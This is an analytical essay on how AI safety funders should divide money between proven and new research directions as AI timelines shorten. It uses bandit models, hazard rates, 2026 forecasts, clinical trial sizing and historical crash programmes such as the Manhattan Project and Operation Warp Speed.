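Cheng, Su and Berry (2003), in *Choosing sample size for a clinical trial using decision analysis*, found that the best trial size grows with the square root of *N* when the aim is to cure as many of the *N* patients as possible. This holds whether doctors already know one treatment's success rate or neither. When one is known and there is time for three stages instead of two, their numerical results put the best first stage at only the cube root of *N*. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination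 of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, extended the square-root result to many other kinds of outcome and checked it in small populations. In one example, there are 100 patients, the standard treatment works half the time, and every success rate is equally likely for the new one. The formula gives a trial size of 10, and the exact answer is 9.

One of their examples measures the horizon in years. It is a trial of a vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, in a community with about 5,400 births a year. Over 20 years that is 108,000 children, and the formula puts 5,613 of them, or 5 per cent, in the trial (the exact optimum is 4,747). If a better vaccine were certain to replace this one after five years, the horizon would be 27,000 children. The formula would then put half as many children in the trial, but they would be 10 per cent of the total.

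In the example with 100 patients, the new treatment looks as good beforehand as the standard one, so patients who enter the trial do no worse on average. If the standard treatment instead works 60 per cent of the time, as the proven option did in the break-even table, they do worse on average. The best trial then has 14 patients out of 400 (3.5 per cent), 7 out of 100 (7 per cent), 2 out of 20 (10 per cent) and 1 out of 5 (20 per cent). With three patients there should be no trial, just as the player in that table should not explore with three rounds left.

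In this case, the share of the budget spent on exploration does fall to zero, because when the horizon is short enough, not even one test is worth its cost. This never happens to a funder with no proven direction, because anything it funds is uncertain.

### Which way the share should move

Suppose the funder in the last example learns that it has 100 rounds instead of the 400 it expected. It should run half as many tests, which would take up twice the share of its rounds. If it learns that it has three rounds instead of the five it expected, both the number and the share should drop to zero. The funder therefore can't tell from shorter timelines alone whether to raise or lower the share. It also has to know roughly how many rounds it has and how much worse it expects a new direction to be than its proven one.

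A funder also has to count the tests it has already done, since all these comparisons are between players who start with no tests done. Suppose a funder had planned 14 tests and has finished seven when it learns that the horizon is 100 rounds in all. It should stop testing more or less at once, because it would have planned only seven had it known the horizon from the start. The exploratory share of its remaining budget then falls from small to nothing. A newcomer that hears the same news still has all seven tests to do, and since tests are worth most at the start, they may take up its entire first year's budget.

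## When the date of the deadline is unknown

All of these calculations assume that the player knows how many rounds the game will last. Funders don't know when transformative AI will arrive, and can at best give each year a probability. One way to express this is a hazard rate, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

### A constant hazard

If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, a grant whose result becomes useful after *t* years meets the deadline with probability (1 − *h*) to the power *t*. Each extra year of waiting multiplies the grant's expected value by 1 − *h*. The hazard rate therefore works like a discount rate, and a constant hazard rate produces the geometric discounting under which Gittins's theorem holds.

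The two-round game shows what this does to exploration. Suppose that the second round happens only with probability *s*. Using the proven option throughout gives *p* + *sp* expected successes. Trying the unknown option first gives 1/2 in the first round and, if there is a second, 1/3 + *p*/2 on average, as before. The two plans are equal when

*p* + *sp* = 1/2 + *s*(1/3 + *p*/2), so *p* = (1/2 + *s*/3)/(1 + *s*/2).

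The break-even rate is 0.500 if the second round never happens, 0.533 if it has an even chance and 0.556 if it is certain. An even chance keeps 60 per cent of the exploration bonus, rather than half, because the player at break-even is then comparing the unknown option with a weaker proven one, and so gains more if the unknown option succeeds.

In longer games, an uncertain end and a fixed one can lead to the same first choice. If the hazard is 20 per cent a year and each round lasts a year, a player can expect five rounds, counting the present one. If every success rate is equally likely for the unknown option, the break-even rate is about 0.64, the same to two decimal places as with exactly five rounds. After four rounds on the proven option, a player with a fixed five rounds has only one left, and the break-even rate has fallen to 0.5. A player with a constant hazard still expects five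 more rounds at that point, so the rate is still 0.64. So if the hazard is constant, a funder has no reason to explore less just because time has passed. It should do so only when it learns that the hazard is higher than it thought.

A constant hazard reduces the expected value of slow projects much more than that of quick ones. The table shows the share of a project's expected value that remains after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

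| Hazard per year | Pays off in 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 1% |

At an annual hazard of 5 per cent, a five-year project must be 23 per cent more valuable than a one-year project to be the better choice. At 20 per cent, it must be about 2.4 times as valuable.

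A funder may be able to delay the deadline, a possibility the bandit model leaves out because the player's choices don't affect when the game ends. If a policy grant helped to slow AI development enough to cut the annual hazard from 20 per cent to 10, every five-year project in the field would keep 59 per cent of its value instead of 33.

### A hazard that changes

A funder's estimate of the hazard is unlikely to stay constant, if only because the funder doesn't know the true rate. Suppose a funder thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 30 per cent a year, because present methods lead straight to transformative AI, or 2 per cent, because something essential is missing. Its estimate for the first year is the average, 16 per cent. If five years then pass without transformative AI, the funder should be about 84 per cent confident that the lower rate is the true one, and its estimate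 should fall to about 6 per cent. The estimate falls because the funder has learned which rate is more likely, not because the true rate has changed.

A funder that treated the initial 16 per cent as permanent would undervalue slow projects. It would calculate that a ten-year project keeps 17 per cent of its value. The correct figure is 42 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the slow world. For the same reason, the expected horizon gets longer once the dangerous early years have passed.

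A falling hazard can also change when a funder should explore. In the earlier example, the proven option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the player expects the unknown option to succeed half the time. Suppose that the game may end after the first round, but that four more rounds are certain if it doesn't. Exploring at once loses 0.1 expected successes if the game ends and gains 0.087 if it goes on. Waiting loses nothing if the game ends and gains 0.033 if it goes on, because the player can start exploring with four rounds left. The player should therefore explore at once only if the chance of going on is at least 65 per cent, and otherwise use the proven option first and explore later. The threshold is lower if more than four rounds would follow, but it never falls below 56 per cent, because each extra round of using what the player has learned adds at most 0.08 expected successes.

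With a known end date, a player never has reason to delay trying the unknown option, since the case for trying it can only weaken while they wait. But a funder that is especially worried about the next year or two can have good reason to scale proven work now and plan to seed new directions if the danger passes. If the hazard is rising instead, waiting to explore makes no sense, because it would leave less time to use what the funder learns.

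### What forecasters expected in early 2026

*Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, gave Ord's forecast for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 3 to 100 years. He compared this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecast something slightly different, AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

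Ord's main point is that both forecasts are very wide, so a single year is a bad summary of either. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. Ord also divided Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, which allows us to estimate the hazard rates it implies. The table gives estimates for both forecasters, assuming each probability is spread evenly over the years in its period.

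| Forecast | Period | Chance of arrival in the period, if not before | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | First 3 years | 10% | 3% |
| Ord | From then to 2038 | 44% | 6% |
| Ord | After 2038, up to year 100 | 80% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | To January 2029 | 28% | 11% |
| Kokotajlo | 2029 to January 2033 | 49% | 15% |
| Kokotajlo | 2033 to January 2037 | 35% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 2037 to about 2051 | 58% | 6% |

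In both forecasts, the hazard (the chance that such AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) rises for some years and then falls. At the start of Kokotajlo's forecast, his median wait was about four years. If no such AI had appeared by January 2033, his median wait from that date would be about eight years. A funder that accepted his forecast should therefore have expected its horizon to shrink at first, and then to grow if the AI had still not appeared.

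Ord concluded that people working on AI risk should plan for the whole range of dates. He thought they probably undervalued work that takes five years or more. He guessed that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to pay off should stay with it about half the time, even after allowing for timelines. His example was his own decision about whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book would keep 80 per cent of its expected value. Under the hazard rates in the table, a ten-year project would keep a little under 60 per cent. It would still be the best option if the second best, a quick project, was less than about 60 per cent as good before allowing for timelines. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

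The guess depends heavily on Ord's own timelines. At a constant hazard of 20 per cent a year, a ten-year project would have to start out about nine times as good as one that pays off at once. He also noted that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work with immediate effects and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

### The evidence for shorter timelines

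By the end of 2026 several forecasters expected transformative AI much sooner, partly because AI systems were improving quickly at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

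The speed of this trend is better established than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

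Converting a time horizon into a date is harder still. Kokotajlo and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used METR's trend to predict when AI would replace the software engineers at a leading AI company. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon AI would need to do this, or whether any finite one would be enough, and they also turned to other methods.

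METR's tasks may also differ from much of the work that matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If choosing good research directions is the bottleneck, progress on checkable software tasks is weaker evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

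A different METR report had more effect on forecasts. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside one leading company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had given an even chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. In November, he and his colleagues all thought that it would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for almost the same milestone had been 2030.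 The new forecasts imply a hazard of roughly 30 to 60 per cent over the following year.

This forecast should be treated with some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The forecasters accept that the model was wrong but have not settled why, and they published quickly while warning of possible errors. Their forecasts had also moved several times before, in both directions. Ord noted in March that Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened somewhat since 2023, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for the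 replacement of software engineers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A funder that rebuilt its portfolio after each update would rarely finish anything, although the group's updates during 2026 all moved towards shorter timelines.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined the board of its foundation, reached a similar view. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his odds as 10 per cent within one year and close to 50 per cent within three if AI companies fail to act. These figures imply a hazard that rises from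 10 per cent in the first year to about 25 per cent in each of the next two.

A takeover is only one possible result of transformative AI, so these figures understate his hazard for transformative AI itself. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development down. Such a system is close to Ord's definition of transformative AI, and the probability is about ten times the hazard that Ord's forecast implied for its first three years. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that his median was still 2038, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thought that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years of experience to do senior jobs well. This could considerably delay its economic effects, but is less reassuring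 about a takeover.

People with shorter timelines have recently forecast AI progress more accurately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

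One unexpectedly fast trend can make every forecast too slow at once, so these errors are not independent tests. They are also more about what AI can do than what it has changed. Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd says they were right. Judging a forecast early can also be misleading. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says her prediction seemed much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original number, although METR used different tasks.

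On balance, the evidence supports a much higher hazard for the next few years than Ord's forecast implied, but it does little to rule out a long wait. This is the situation of the funder who is unsure whether the true hazard is 30 per cent or 2 per cent. Someone who gave equal weight to Ord's forecast and Christiano's 1 in 3 would have a first-year hazard of about 18 per cent. That is low enough that they should still explore at once in the earlier example, where the chance of going on has to be at least 65 per cent. Someone who accepts the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues puts the chance of reaching 2028 without such AI at 35 to 65 per cent, and should use the proven option first.

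Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A funder needs to account for the chance that someone does, which lowers the hazard.

### Leverage

So far we have assumed that a success is worth the same whenever transformative AI arrives, provided the success comes in time. But the same grant may do more good under some timelines than others. Leverage is how much difference a unit of money or work makes if a given timeline turns out to be correct. A funder should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by its leverage. If a funder thinks early arrival has a 20 per cent chance and late arrival 80 per cent, but that its money does four times as much good in the early case, it should give the two cases equal weight.

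Funders have good reasons to expect more leverage if transformative AI comes early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each contribution will count for more. The systems will resemble present ones, which makes it easier to aim research at them. The danger is probably also greater, because the world will have had less time to prepare. A funder that wrongly prepares for an early date also still has time to change its plans, which it may not have if it wrongly prepares for a late one.

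The last reason leads some people to recommend doing short-timelines work now and leaving the rest for later. But some work takes a long time because its steps have to happen in order. A social movement grows from its existing members, and an international agreement may need years of preparation. Exploration is often like this too, since its benefit comes from the later choices it informs. Postponing exploration makes sense if the next round is unusually likely to be the last. Otherwise, the funder loses rounds in which it could have used what exploring would have taught it.

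Other considerations favour planning for later dates. Many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. A future US government may be more receptive to safety regulation than the current one. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if transformative AI comes soon may do more good by preparing for futures in which humanity has a real chance of avoiding it.

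In Forethought's note on leverage, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover and AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied together their estimates of four probabilities: that no small group seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe occurs, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that society goes on to reflect and combine its views well. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's were 0.044 and 0.068. The future after a 2035 transition was worth about 29 per cent more than after a 2027 one by her estimate, and 54 per cent more by his. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

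By these estimates, preventing a given amount of takeover risk is worth more in 2035 than in 2027, so someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29 or 54 per cent more then. Taylor and MacAskill think that well-placed researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet this condition. They advise funders to focus closer to 2035, partly because with more time, funders are more likely to be able to spend large sums on AIs that are capable researchers but still under human control.

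Both describe many of the underlying probabilities as guesses, and their totals differ by a factor of about five. Their ratios are closer together, but even the larger ratio would barely change the case for exploring. In the two-round game with an even chance of a second round, suppose that every success counts 54 per cent more if the second round happens. The player should then act as if the probability of a second round were 61 per cent, which raises the break-even rate from 0.533 to 0.539. Leverage would have to differ several-fold between timelines to change a funder's strategy. Such a difference is possible for money in particular, since large sums are hard to spend effectively before an early deadline.

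A single funder also doesn't have to cover every date. Ord told Wiblin that he would like people to specialise in different horizons so that the field as a whole covers the range. A small foundation could then usefully ask which dates other funders are neglecting.

### How fast to spend

Short timelines have a more direct consequence for how quickly a foundation should spend its money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this decision for the AI safety field, before the recent changes in forecasts. The deadline in their model is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single funder controls all the money and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The rest earns a return. Research and influence together make the world more prepared, and the chance of a good outcome depends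 on how prepared it is when AGI arrives. The funder looks for the spending plan that maximizes this chance, given that the date is uncertain.

Cook and Corlouer found that the best plan usually spent between 5 and 35 per cent of the available capital each year, when the field was spending at most about 3 per cent. The highest rate was for a median arrival date of 2030 and a very difficult safety problem. At medium difficulty, the best rate over the decade fell from about 30 per cent a year with a 2030 median to about 12 per cent with a 2040 median. Money that a funder has not spent when the deadline arrives is useless for this purpose, so a higher chance of the deadline arriving in any given year is a reason to spend sooner. The percentages depended on inputs that Cook and Corlouer described as guesses, and 2030 was the earliest median date they considered at the time.

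The model treats all research as a single quantity that the funder can buy, so it leaves out the choice between research directions and anything the funder might learn about them. A funder could therefore follow its recommendation to spend a third of the endowment in a year equally well by tripling an established team or by starting five new ones.

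## How many rounds of learning fit before the deadline

Forecasters state their timelines in years, but break-even rates depend on how many rounds of learning are left. A funder can estimate that number by dividing the time left by the time a grant takes to produce evidence that can guide the next decision. Five years allow two rounds if that takes 30 months, and five rounds if it takes one year. If every success rate is equally likely for the new direction, the break-even rate is 0.556 with two rounds and 0.636 with five. So if two funders both expect five years and have the same proven direction with a success rate of 0.6, the one that makes 30-month grants should scale that direction, while the one that makes one-year grants should try something new.

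A funder whose timelines shorten may be able to shorten its grant rounds too. Two and a half years allow five rounds of six-month pilots, the same number as five years of one-year grants, so the case for exploring is as strong as before. Shorter rounds also help when the date of the deadline is unknown. If the chance that the deadline arrives in any given year, assuming it hasn't already, doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected number of one-year rounds falls from five to 2.5, but switching to six-month rounds raises it to 4.4.

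Administration takes time too. If a funder needs three months to read the results of a one-year grant and decide on the next, five years allow four rounds instead of five.

### When shorter rounds teach less

The conversion assumes that people learn as much from a shorter round as from a longer one, and that its payoff falls only in proportion to its length. The proportional fall in payoffs doesn't change the comparison, because it affects the new direction and the proven one equally. But if a shorter round gives a less reliable result, exploring is worth less. In the two-round game, suppose the player sees only an early sign of whether the first try succeeded, and the sign is wrong one time in four. After an encouraging sign, the unknown option's expected success rate is 0.583 instead of 0.667. The break-even rate falls from 0.556 to 0.528, which halves the exploration bonus.

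Start-up time also takes up a larger share of a shorter grant. If a new team needs four months to hire its staff, a one-year grant pays for eight months of research and a six-month grant pays for only two, so halving the grant's length removes three quarters of the research.

Some projects can't produce early evidence of whether they will succeed. A funder can judge a training programme only after its graduates have been working for a while, and a foundational research project may have little to show after six months whether or not it will eventually succeed. Reviewing such projects every six months gives the funder more decisions but hardly any more evidence. Short experiments on existing AI systems suit short rounds much better, and AI agents that run experiments could shorten those rounds further.

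### Testing several directions at once

A funder can also learn more in the same time by testing directions side by side. Suppose there is time for one round of pilots, after which the funder will scale the best option it has. Assume that the proven direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and that each new direction's success rate is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Assume also that a pilot reveals its direction's success rate exactly.

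With one pilot, there is a 70 per cent chance that the new direction turns out worse than the proven one, and the funder then scales the proven one. There is a 30 per cent chance that the new direction is better, in which case its success rate is 0.85 on average. The expected rate of whatever the funder scales is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.745. In general, with *k* pilots and a proven direction that succeeds at rate *p*, it is

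1 − (1 − *p*^(*k*+1))/(*k* + 1).

| Pilots | Expected success rate of the direction scaled | Gain from the last pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | – |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.834 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.893 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.903 | 0.009 |

Whether another pilot is worth its cost depends on how many projects the funder can support afterwards. Suppose the final stage will support 100 projects, and each pilot costs as much as two successful projects are worth. The fourth pilot adds about 2.4 expected successes and the fifth about 1.9, so the funder should run four. The funder should run eight pilots if the final stage will support 200 projects, one if it will support 50, and none if it will support fewer than about 44.

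Running pilots in parallel saves time, but if a nearer deadline halves the number of projects the funder can scale up, from 100 to 50, the best number of pilots still falls from four to one.

These results also depend heavily on the assumption that pilots reveal success rates exactly. Suppose instead that each pilot produces a single success or failure. A direction that succeeds once has an expected rate of 0.667, which is still below 0.7, so the funder would scale the proven direction no matter how many pilots it ran or how they turned out. If each pilot produces two results, a direction that succeeds both times has an expected rate of 0.75 and is worth scaling. Four of these pilots give an overall expected rate of 0.740, slightly less than one perfectly informative pilot gives. A funder with money for several weak tests may do better to spend it on one good test.

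### Parallel development and the cost of delay

Economists worked on this problem during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to fund. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance was large, the best approach was quite uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

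*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force may build several prototypes at once but finishes only one, choosing a good design if it has one.

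With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Two prototypes lower these to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the second makes it less likely that the Air Force will have to finish a bad design. A third raises the expected cost to about $91 million but saves another four months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. The Air Force could abandon a bad design and start again, building at most three prototypes. This would lower the expected cost to $80.4 million but raise the expected time to 65.7 months. Testing in sequence is slower than testing in parallel, but it costs less because an early success makes the later tests unnecessary. It has a further advantage if the designers learn from each failure.

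In Nelson's example, delay costs a little more each month. With a hard deadline, the best choice depends on when the deadline falls. A good design takes 40 months and a bad one 70, so with less than 40 months left, no number of prototypes helps. With 40 to 60 months left, the Air Force needs a good design from its first set of prototypes. The chance of having one is 40 per cent with one prototype, 64 per cent with two, 78 per cent with three and 87 per cent with four. With 60 months or more, there is time to replace a bad first prototype with a second, and with 70 or more, there is time to finish even a bad design. Parallel testing is therefore most valuable when there is time for one attempt but not two. A safety funder whose pilots take a year, and whose successful projects need another two years to be useful, would be in this position with three to four years left.

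### How many decision points are enough

Funders can run tests in batches, rather than all at once or one at a time. Scherer calculated the best plan for experiments that each cost $1,000 and have a 1 per cent chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments have to run in the first year, the best number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance of at least one success. If the researcher can spread them over two years and stop after a success, the best plan allows for up to 174 and gives an 83 per cent chance. The second stage raises the expected profit substantially, but third and fourth stages add little. The benefits in this example last for decades, so waiting a year loses only a small part of them. A funder with a near deadline would lose more by waiting.

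Research on bandit problems supports the same conclusion. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies a player who sees payoffs only at the end of each batch of choices, as when doctors try two treatments on a group of patients and wait for the results before treating the next group. The paper measures regret in the worst case, where the gap between the two treatments is whatever size makes regret largest.

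With two batches, the doctors can only explore and then commit, and regret grows as *T* to the power 2/3, where *T* is the number of patients. The exponent falls to 4/7 with three batches and 8/15 with four, ignoring logarithmic factors, and to 1/2 if the doctors get results after every patient. If the number of patients rises a hundredfold, regret rises about 22-fold with two batches, 14-fold with three and 12-fold with four, compared with tenfold when the doctors can adjust after every patient.

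Most of the benefit of adjusting thus comes from the first two or three decision points. Doctors need about log₂(log *T*) batches to match the best possible growth rate, so squaring the number of patients adds only one batch. The first batch should be small and the later ones larger. Equal batches work badly when there are few of them, because the first is then larger than it needs to be if one treatment is clearly better.

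Perchet and colleagues give an example in which doctors have to wait six months to see whether an intervention worked. Their batched method would take a year and a half, while a batched version of the UCB rule could need as many as 56 batches, or 28 years. In simulations with normally distributed payoffs and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their method with five batches did better than the UCB version with about 50.

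A funder with time for only three rounds therefore hasn't necessarily lost most of what it could learn, if each round contains many tests. The bonus falls so quickly in the break-even table because the table allows only one test per round. A batch in a clinical trial may contain hundreds of patients, while a funder may have five or ten pilots, each with its own team and definition of success, so most funders are somewhere between the two cases.

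### Crash programmes in war and in a pandemic

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is perhaps the best-known case of parallel research under a deadline. Its leaders needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and there were several possible ways to produce them. In 1941 a British committee dismissed all of them except gaseous diffusion, which separates the lighter form of uranium by passing a gas through a porous barrier. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project (2010), by May 1942 the American leaders had "plenty of money, but too little time". That month they considered four methods, couldn't tell which was best, and decided to push all four towards production.

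Gaseous diffusion, the British committee's favourite method, soon ran into trouble because engineers struggled to make a suitable barrier. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, in 1943 the project reduced the gaseous diffusion plant to a supplier of partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant. The Army later added a third method, thermal diffusion, as a backup. The project needed all three plants to enrich enough uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war. Plutonium, which the British committee had also dismissed, went into the Nagasaki bomb. Centrifuge research received much of the early funding, according to the Nuclear Museum, but produced no workable machine during the war, and the Army stopped supporting it in January 1944.

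Scherer counts five methods. He reports that planners in May 1942 expected each to cost about $100 million, and that opinions about which was most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. An early decision to scale the apparent leader could easily have failed. In the pilot calculation, the funder uses only the best direction and gets nothing further from the others, but at the uranium plants, three enrichment methods each did part of the job. Safety methods might combine similarly, for example if one catches dangerous behaviour that another misses.

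Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, used the same approach in 2020. Companies usually develop a vaccine one step at a time, partly because each phase of testing helps them decide whether to pay for the next. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US government's auditor, the programme supported six vaccine candidates based on three technologies, and the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. In *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), the general who helped lead the programme told the Senate that the programme paid for large-scale manufacturing while the vaccines were still in early testing. Doses of a successful vaccine would then be ready at once, though the government would lose the money it had spent on manufacturing any that failed.

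Regulators authorised the first two Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) describes an August 2020 model that gave RNA vaccines a lower chance of success than those based on older technologies. In the model, an RNA vaccine in the last phase of trials had about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding, which included reaching large-scale production quickly, compared with 29 per cent for a similar vaccine based on an older technology. No single candidate was likely to succeed, so the model favoured investing in many.

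In the same model, the choice of candidates matters as well as their number, because candidates of the same type could all fail for the same reason. Under the model's assumptions, the chance that at least one RNA vaccine of a given type succeeds never exceeds 43 per cent, however many a government supports. By spreading its money across technologies, a government could raise the chance of at least one success towards 90 per cent. Likewise, five safety pilots that all depend on the same assumption about how AI systems work give a funder much less protection than five that depend on different assumptions.

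Ahuja and colleagues also estimated that governments had invested too little. By their estimate, the United States could have finished vaccinating its population in March 2021 instead of July if it had built as much capacity as their model recommended, with extra benefits worth $167 billion. They admit that more vaccines worked than their model predicted, which may have been luck or may mean that they underestimated the chances of success. Public money also doesn't account for all of the success. The government agreed to buy doses from Pfizer, one of the first two successful companies, but Pfizer built its factories at its own risk. People cite the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed partly because they succeeded, so these projects are better evidence of how parallel research can work than of how often it does.

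Both programmes also had a clear test of success. Engineers could measure how much uranium a plant had enriched. Vaccine companies compared infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in trials of 30,000 to 50,000 participants, and Perna says the companies agreed on common measures so that their results could be compared. A safety funder often has no such test. It may want to know whether a method would control AI systems much more capable than any that exist, and a pilot on present systems can give only indirect evidence. Its pilots are then more like the ones that produce one or two noisy results each than the ones that reveal the true success rate.

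The programmes' budgets were also large compared with the cost of each attempt. The US government could support six vaccines and still pay to manufacture whichever ones worked. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the pandemic cost the world economy about $500 billion a month, so the $13 billion the government had committed was less than one day's loss. The stakes in AI safety may be even higher, but high stakes don't give a foundation more money. If its budget is fixed, money spent on pilots can't be used for scaling, and new teams may compete with established ones for the same experienced researchers.

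### Work that has to be done in sequence

More money and teams can't shorten work in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Even Operation Warp Speed did some steps in sequence. GAO found that every company collected initial safety data from a small number of people before starting its large trials, and regulators waited for about two months of monitoring after the second dose before authorising the first two vaccines.

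If a research agenda has four such steps and each takes 18 months, it will take six years whether the funder supports one team or ten. Extra teams may make each step more likely to succeed, but with five years left none of them will finish. Studies of how existing AI systems behave are usually easier to divide than theoretical work that needs new concepts, since many people can test different systems or behaviours at once. In theoretical work, researchers may have to use a flawed framework for several years before anyone understands the problem well enough to replace it.

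A funder who thinks safety depends mainly on this kind of work has reason to start it early, since a year lost at the beginning is hard to make up later. But if the later steps won't fit before the deadline, and neither other people nor AI systems can complete them faster, starting early isn't enough, and the remaining option is to push the deadline back.

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who assumed that AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years, recommended that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on gaining time, up from about 20 per cent when they wrote. Such work includes tests that could persuade a company to delay a dangerous system, and research that makes the risks more concrete to AI developers. One reason they give is that a delay helps everyone in the field at once. They think a delay just before the deadline would be especially valuable, because the field would then have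 more researchers and understand the systems better. They also think it plausible that a year of research with the help of advanced AI would be worth five to ten years without it. For funders with one-year rounds and two rounds left, a year's delay would raise the break-even rate from 0.556 to 0.591.

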